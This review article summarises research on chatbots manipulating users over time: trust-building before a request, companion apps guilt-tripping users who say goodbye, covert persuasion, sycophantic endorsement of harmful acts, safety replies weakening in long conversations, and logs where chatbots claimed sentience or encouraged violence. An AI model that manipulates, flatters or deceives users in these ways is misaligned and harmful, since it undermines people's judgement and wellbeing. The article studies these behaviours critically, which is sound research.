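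The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, thought they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, they texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. All the conversations were platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

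About ten participants (46%) did what the AI partner asked, compared with four (18%) for the human partner. Participants rated the AI significantly higher for overall trust, emotional trust and connection. They also rated it higher for reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant. They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

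The study shows that an AI system can win people's trust over a week and then get some of them to do what it asks. It does not show that the week made them more compliant, because neither the AI nor the human partners made the request to anyone on the first day. The AI may have been more attentive than the human partners or better at asking. The partners also recommended different apps, so some people may have preferred the app the AI suggested. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and were probably less skilled than experienced scammers.

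The size of the gap is uncertain because the study had only 22 people; another 10 had enrolled but dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The participants thought they were talking to a person, whereas people who use ChatGPT or Replika generally know they are talking to a chatbot.

Scammers spend weeks building a relationship with a victim, presumably because it helps, but they also drop people who express doubts, reply rarely or have little money. The victims who remain when the scammer asks for money were therefore more trusting than average from the start. Weeks of messages may also make people more compliant, but it's impossible to tell from the losses alone how much the messages add to this selection effect.

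Filters that check one message at a time miss this kind of manipulation. Gressel and colleagues used three standard moderation tools to check 250 simulated conversations from the trust-building stages. The tools flagged some of the conversations, but only because they misclassified innocent remarks.

### Warmth and personal details

If rapport and personal knowledge make people easier to influence, a warm chatbot that knows something about its user should be more persuasive than an impersonal one. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this in *Personalized to Persuade* with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same arguments against the experts.

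The versions differed only in presentation. One was warm, with greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". A second related its arguments to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth or personal context alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, though they did not test this.

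The changes in presentation had no detectable effect on what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Warmth and personal context did not significantly increase trust in the assistant either, so there was no sign that they influenced people by making them more trusting.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few compliments make people easier to persuade. They are weaker evidence about rapport, which takes longer than one conversation to develop. The personal details came from a form that participants had filled in minutes earlier, and nothing in their lives depended on the flood barrier. A chatbot that brings up a fear someone confided to it three months ago might have a very different effect.

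### Appeals when users say goodbye

Some companion apps use emotional appeals to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, people did so between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

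The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations with each of six companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Five of the apps gave a manipulative reply 37.4% of the time on average:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%

The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never sent manipulative replies. In the other apps, these replies came after only four exchanges, so they were not limited to established users.

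De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five appeals from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and its reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

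| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
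| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers did not test the remaining type, in which the app ignored the goodbye. It made up 3% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined several appeals.

All five appeals kept people talking for longer. The hint worked by making them curious, while other appeals made people angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any of the five. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

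Keeping someone on an app for an extra minute and a half does little harm on one evening. It may matter more if it happens every night to someone who is trying to cut down.

A further experiment with 1,160 people came close to the ideal test of susceptibility. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to the chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes and then receive either a neutral goodbye or the hint. The hint worked equally well after both conversation lengths. However, ten minutes is a very small difference in prior contact, and the curiosity that the hint relies on doesn't depend on a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to guilt or obligation might work better after much longer or more intimate contact.

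### Moral judgements two weeks later

The effects of separate conversations could also add up, but only if each effect lasts until the next conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how long such effects last in 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong.

Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above the midpoint and for strictness if they had rated it below. For another four acts, they talked to a different chatbot about subjects unrelated to morality.

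When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell immediately from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 when 47 participants returned 14 to 16 days later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had both low enough starting ratings and follow-up results. Ratings of the other acts did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the later changes were not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the effects lasted.

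The chatbot had less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. The overall shift was small and had disappeared by the follow-up.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can realise that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it. The design also has a problem, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation for the shift.

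If the effects of one conversation last for two weeks, a second conversation could add to them. But each participant had only one session with the persuasive chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether a second would have persuaded them further, or whether the first had made them more open to its arguments.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest test of repeated persuasion so far, which found almost no effect. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states. Over the first four weeks of use, participants' trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to different versions of the service for eight weeks.

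One version argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. It hid this purpose, so its influence was deceptive even when its arguments were sound. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing.

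One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But more exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give it the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more.

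People who had trusted the service more before the persuasion began moved slightly further (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This experiment tested whether small, repeated attempts at persuasion add up, and they barely did. It is a weaker test of whether repeated contact makes people easier to persuade, because everyone had the same four weeks to get used to the service. The open argument also came from a separate chatbot inside a survey, so it can't show how persuasive the familiar chatbot would have been if it had argued openly. In another sample, a single conversation about basic income moved people with no history with the chatbot by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, so a large effect doesn't require long prior use.

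One result points in the other direction. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people completed 12 tasks with replies that were either neutral or manipulative, such as appeals to expert authority. The researchers followed them for a week and found that three or more manipulative exchanges were associated with a 28% slower return to normal behaviour. However, they estimated this speed with a model adapted from epidemiology, and the association doesn't prove that the extra exchanges caused the slower return. Slower recovery also doesn't mean people are easier to manipulate next time, though it would give repeated attempts more chance to add up.

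### When people notice

Repeated attempts also give people more opportunities to notice what is happening. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of noticing each manipulative message, whatever happened before. After 20 messages, the chance of having noticed at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

People become harder to persuade when they suspect a chatbot has a motive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's success in correcting mistaken beliefs by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by conversations with it.

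Even the restrained persuasion in the eight-week experiment made some people suspicious. Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary version did. They were also less willing to keep using it, although their trust in it did not fall detectably. Cruder appeals are riskier for companies. People who read a goodbye in which the chatbot refused to let the user go scored 28 points higher on intention to quit than those who read a neutral one.

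Being wary does not always protect people, though. People rated the hint about something they would miss as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more likely to want to quit. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a product that a chatbot was promoting, even though the researchers had warned them and labelled it "Sponsored". Without the warning and label, about 61% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, only 40.7% chose a promoted product, perhaps because it had to promote products less forcefully. A chatbot may therefore persuade more people by promoting a product openly than by hiding the promotion.

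People can also mistake manipulation for honest error, as some did with the deliberately misleading advisers described earlier. If people pay less attention as a chatbot becomes familiar, the 5% chance in the example above would shrink with use. None of these experiments measured whether the effect of growing familiarity outweighs the extra chances to notice manipulation.

### How strong is the case?

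The idea that repeated contact makes people easier to manipulate is still an inference. It assumes that a chatbot's manipulative messages work better as people come to feel closer to it and tell it more. The farewell experiment and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion did not find this, but neither involved the long, intimate relationships in which it seems most likely. Repeated contact could also make some lonely users more compliant and some sceptical users more wary, which could leave the average effect close to zero.

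A proper test would need to be large. Suppose that one conversation moves new users by 0.36 standard deviations, and that a long history makes the same conversation half as effective again, moving people by 0.54. The researchers need to detect the difference of 0.18. Because they are comparing two effects, each with its own control group, the earlier formula for sample size doubles:

people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.18² ≈ 970

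With four groups, the study would need nearly 3,900 people, or fewer if researchers measured their opinions beforehand. It would also have to avoid exploiting people's attachment to the chatbot. Researchers could use the harmless request from the romance-scam study, with some people receiving it on the first day and others after a month or more.

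## How does unsafe behaviour come to seem normal?

Unsafe behaviour can come to seem normal when people judge each new risk against the last one they got away with, instead of the standard they started from. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this explanation, which she calls the normalisation of deviance, by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

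### The Challenger launch decision

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

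For years before the Challenger accident, O-rings had come back damaged from flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, compared NASA's decisions to keep flying to Russian roulette. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains how she concluded from NASA's records that this comparison was wrong. For example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985, then waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. A waiver at NASA was a formal document that recorded an extra review, but the commission thought it meant managers were ignoring a safety rule. The managers and engineers correctly believed they were following the rules.

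Vaughan found that the same sequence of five steps recurred launch after launch:

1. A shuttle returned with unexpected damage, a sign of possible danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

When the shuttle came back safely, NASA used the damage it had just accepted as the standard for judging the next damage. Suppose a team accepts 10% more wear each time than the last. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten rounds the team accepts about 2.6 times as much wear as it did at first (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

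Safe returns were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or 38%.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes the conditions that allowed this to continue:

- Nothing terrible happened for a long time, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable.
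- The warnings were ambiguous. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage seemed too unusual to recur, and some happened so often that it looked routine.
- NASA had reasons to keep flying, because its annual funding depended partly on meeting its schedule. It stopped flights for clear threats, but not for a long study of an ambiguous one.
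- The people who could have intervened depended on the project's own engineers for information. Day-long arguments about risk had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review.

After the Challenger accident, some of the managers responsible were transferred and others retired early. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after it had accepted damage from falling foam for years in much the same way. Vaughan concludes that replacing people does little if their successors face the same conditions. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected that her account made him and his colleagues "sound like puppets".

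### Vaughan's theory applied to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies building AI face similar conditions. Competition puts the burden of proof on staff who want to delay a release. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety policies, so outsiders have little power to stop a gradual decline in standards.

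The argument is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". They compare AI companies with three organisations whose decisions ended in disaster, so the comparison can't show how often the same pressures end harmlessly. A company that relaxes a safety policy may be getting careless, or it may have learned that the old policy was too strict. They suggest checking whether the change followed new information about safety, which would point to learning, or moves by competitors, which would point to normalisation, but they leave this test to future research. They note that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA was, but doubt that awareness is enough.

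Their paper is about companies, but standards can also shift during everyday chatbot use. Users may change what they are willing to do or how carefully they check a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot may write things late in a conversation that it would have refused at the start.

### The user's own conduct

Suppose a man reads his girlfriend's messages while she is out of the room. He feels guilty and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. It replies that his worry is understandable, given how distant she has been. She never finds out. A month later he secretly turns on location tracking on her phone. A year earlier he would have called this spying, but now it seems like a small step from reading her messages.

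He now compares what he does with the last thing he did. Normally other people would correct him. His girlfriend would be furious, and a friend would probably be shocked. But neither of them knows, and the chatbot has only his version of events.

A chatbot could still object, but research suggests that chatbots do so less often than people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts, which included requests for advice, personal disputes and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The disputes were 2,000 Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged that the poster behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these.

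One person wrote that they had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

Among replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed an average of 47% of the harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature. The typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 descriptions, so it explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of all the acts described.

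#### Effects on people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot with similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's conflict.

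When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A friendly tone made no significant difference to how much the replies changed participants' judgement, and neither did telling them that a reply came from an AI system or a person.

Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". This could make the problem worse over time, because someone who thinks they have already received a neutral opinion has less reason to ask a friend for one.

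The study can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval, because it had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral version and found no increase in blame after one conversation.

These experiments also tested only one step of normalisation. For a person's standards to keep slipping, each change in judgement has to last until the next occasion, and the person then has to go further. In the small Hong Kong experiment described earlier, changes in moral judgement lasted for two weeks. Acceptance can also grow with practice. For example, people became more comfortable sharing intimate information after five days of relationship advice. But none of these experiments tested whether people went on to do something worse.

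### How carefully users check answers

Suppose a woman who runs a small charity uses a chatbot to write reports for its funders. In the first month she checks every figure against the accounts. The second month is busy, so she checks only the totals. By the sixth month she reads the reports only for tone, and this feels like a proper check because it is nearly the same as what she did the month before.

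An embarrassing error would normally make her more careful. But the funder may not notice a wrong figure for a year, if ever, and she finds fewer errors herself as she checks less.

Even when she finds an error, she may wrongly think she has fixed its cause. NASA's engineers used a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. The charity worker might add "double-check all figures" to her request and find that the next ten reports are correct. If the chatbot makes a mistake in one report in 20, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of ten correct reports in a row even if her instruction does nothing.

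Checking less is sometimes sensible. She may have learned that the chatbot copies totals reliably but often gets percentages wrong, and so spend her time on the percentages. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose for companies could be adapted to tell this apart from carelessness. She has probably learned something if she checks less after comparing many answers with the accounts, but her standard has probably slipped if she checks less after a busy week and never goes back to her old routine.

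### The model's replies in a long conversation

A model's replies can also become less safe as a conversation goes on, partly because the model writes each reply by continuing a text that includes its earlier ones. If it has agreed with a user's last five complaints about his girlfriend, that text shows an assistant that agrees with him, so the model is more likely to agree with the next complaint.

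The same thing happens in harmless settings. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, a model playing a controller answered "Roger" three times in a row, then failed to hand an aircraft over to the next facility. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with what the real controllers had said, it made the handover correctly. With simpler instructions, however, the model did about as well with its own earlier replies as with the real ones.

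*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested precedent more directly by keeping the question the same and changing what the model had done just before. Llama 3.1 tended to repeat its previous behaviour, and did so more strongly for sycophancy and refusing requests than for making up facts. Precedent can also keep a model safe, since one refusal makes another more likely.

The topic of a conversation can also affect a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character during simulated conversations. Qwen 3 32B's activity changed little when the user wanted help with code or writing. It moved much further when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or asked philosophical questions about AI, even though nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Such a change isn't necessarily unsafe, but it is worrying if a model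 becomes less predictable during an emotional conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that the values a model expressed could also shift towards the user's over several turns.

#### Why safety training may not carry over

If most of the examples used in safety training are short, a model mainly learns how to respond to dangerous messages that have little text before them. It has had much less training on the same messages when they follow thousands of words of friendly agreement. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests another possible reason for unsafe replies late in a conversation, which is that models use information in long texts unevenly.

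Tests that Anthropic published for its late-2025 models show that a good first reply can reveal little about later ones. The table gives the share of responses about suicide and self-harm that were appropriate.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn test | Continuing a real conversation with an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
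| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models did almost equally well on single messages but very differently in longer conversations. The tests used different situations, so the differences between columns don't measure the effect of length alone. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem. But when Opus 4.5 continued conversations in which an older model may have been sycophantic, it changed course appropriately only 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes this partly to a trade-off between being warm and pushing back. Newer Claude models have done better on a similar test.

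Precedent probably doesn't explain every decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 on the second follow-up, possibly because the follow-up questions were harder.

Users could try to correct a model that has drifted, but those who like its replies have no reason to, and correction doesn't always work. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that telling a small model to ignore its earlier answers about videos did not make it more accurate (54.7%, compared with 58.0% without the instruction). Users may also push a model towards worse replies. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often in conversations where users pushed back.

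### How well does the analogy fit?

Vaughan could trace how NASA's standards changed because the agency kept detailed records. She had more than 122,000 pages of documents, including the engineers' assessment of the risks before each launch. A hospital may also have a written rule against putting patients' notes into a chatbot, so a nurse who starts doing it on busy nights has clearly departed from a standard. But the man who tracks his girlfriend has no written rule to break, and nobody has set how many figures a charity worker should check.

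When there is no rule to measure behaviour against, researchers can compare a person's judgement now with that person's earlier judgement. If the man thought secret tracking was wrong in January and thinks it is reasonable in June, his standard has changed. But someone has to ask him in January, because by June he may not remember thinking differently. His chat history could help, though it contains only what he chose to tell the chatbot.

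Vaughan's description of ambiguous warnings applies well to individuals. In her earlier research on couples who separated, she found that the signs of trouble were also mixed, weak or routine, so the partner being left often noticed too late. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US health agency, compares the normalisation of deviance to status quo bias, people's tendency to stick with what they already do or believe. The comparison makes it more plausible that one person can normalise a risk alone. Status quo bias might also explain much of this behaviour without a theory of organisations.

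The organisational parts of the theory apply less well to a lone user, who has no launch schedule and no chain of reviews that filters out bad news. The nearest equivalents are a tired nurse's wish to finish her shift and a chatbot that has been given only one side of a quarrel.

The analogy is weakest for the model. NASA's engineers became more confident because shuttles came back, but a model usually receives no information about what happened after its last reply. Its precedents also disappear when the user starts a new conversation, unless a memory feature carries them over.

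A change in standards isn't always harmful. Vaughan considers the gradual acceptance of anomalies part of all change, and suggests that it may help explain how societies became more open about sex after the Victorian era. To show that a user has normalised something unsafe, researchers need separate evidence of danger, such as the chance that a patient's notes will leak, because the nurse's earlier unease is not enough.

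## Is unsafe behaviour being normalised in deployed chatbots?

There is only incomplete evidence that unsafe behaviour gradually becomes normal for chatbots and their users in everyday use. Deployed chatbots sometimes endorse delusions or respond badly to people in crisis, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Experienced users of one coding agent also let it do more without approval, though this may often be sensible. Very little published data shows whether chatbots have changed what users are willing to do, because most studies so far look at single conversations.

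### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The broadest evidence comes from a team led from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

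- In reality distortion, the chatbot leads the person to believe that the forest is only scrubland.
- In value judgement distortion, the person cares about the forest, but the chatbot pressures them into putting economic needs first.
- In action distortion, the person wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so they have the chatbot write a public comment, which fails to express their view.

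A small model first filtered out conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild reality distortion, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Opus also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental-health crisis or isolation.

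When people rated some of the same conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Severe ratings were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were less common, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At these rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion and about 300,000 would show signs of a severely vulnerable user.

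The averages also hide large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

#### What happened in the worst conversations

The researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect users' privacy. In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or the authorities were targeting them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. In another, Claude wrote users' romantic messages across 50 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

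A third group comes closest to normalisation of a user's own conduct. Claude confidently judged people the users were in conflict with, and users cited these judgements to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives and business opponents. The summary does not show whether those users would have acted differently without Claude.

Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs usually got worse as they went on. The user typically sought confirmation, received it and built on it. This pattern may partly reflect how the researchers chose the conversations, because one that starts normally has to get worse to be rated badly. But they chose conversations about moral judgements and actions in the same way, and most of those stayed at about the same level. Escalation therefore seems to be a real feature of conversations about doubtful beliefs.

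#### Potential harm and actual harm

These ratings measure the potential for harm. Someone who has Claude write a difficult message to their sister may get exactly the message they wanted, and a transcript rarely shows their values or what they did next.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), for action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and for value judgements in none. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

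Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people may not notice the harm or may never return to tell the chatbot about it. However, a model judged what counted as a sign of harm, and with rates this low, a few mistakes in every 10,000 conversations would change the figures considerably.

The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asked for help with one message in March was asking for help with 20 by June. Its first filter removed conversations where users showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower people to do harm. That suits a study of whether AI disempowers people, but it may have excluded some users whose own conduct was becoming unsafe, such as a man who wants help tracking his girlfriend's phone.

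#### Higher ratings and a rise over time

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. But they rated conversations much lower than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and shown signs of regret. This suggests that users penalise a chatbot only when they notice the harm, so their ratings give its developer little warning of harm they miss. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, though, so users may have liked something other than the distorting replies.

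Training may not correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Preference models score possible replies during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite distortion. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

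The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued for several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

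The rise could even come partly from Claude making fewer mistakes. Suppose users rate 100 conversations in a month, of which 50 are complaints about errors and 4 others are worrying. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 75 conversations, and the same 4 worrying ones make up 5.3% of the total instead of 4%.

These data compare different sets of conversations from month to month, so they can't show whether anyone's standards changed. If the same people were handing more and more decisions to chatbots, that might be normalisation.

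### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer people in much more detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Companion work by Mehta and colleagues examines how users and chatbots influence each other.

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers surveyed people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

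They then developed 28 codes, or labels, for the content of a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message. It agreed with the majority of human coders about 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages, but did much worse on some codes. It agreed with people only slightly more often than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

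In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Chatbots did this in 21.2% of all their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

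After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far the conversation had already progressed. Claims of sentience were also followed by longer conversations. Affection may keep people talking, but people who already feel attached probably talk for longer anyway and invite more affection. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards against such replies may weaken as a conversation grows.

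#### Replies to talk of suicide or violence

Because these messages were sensitive, two of the researchers checked every one that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled violent. The table shows how often the chatbots responded in each way. One response could count in more than one category.

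| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts | To violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or pointed to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's introduction and chart both say the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, but one passage says 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

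In one case, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he would kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

Replies like these are unsafe. But the percentages combine messages from early and late in users' chat histories, so they don't show whether the chatbots became less safe over time or were unsafe from the start.

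#### Why the study can't give a prevalence

To appear in this study, a person had to come to harm, recognise it (or have a relative who did), hear about the research and agree to share very private messages. The researchers also selected only logs that contained delusions, so the presence of delusions in all 19 does not show how common such cases are. The main percentages are shares of messages, so a few people with very long histories can account for much of the total.

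The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of the behaviours can occur in ordinary conversations. If unharmed users receive just as many declarations of affection, the affection alone can't explain the delusions. The researchers also had no formal diagnoses, so they can't say how many participants were already ill.

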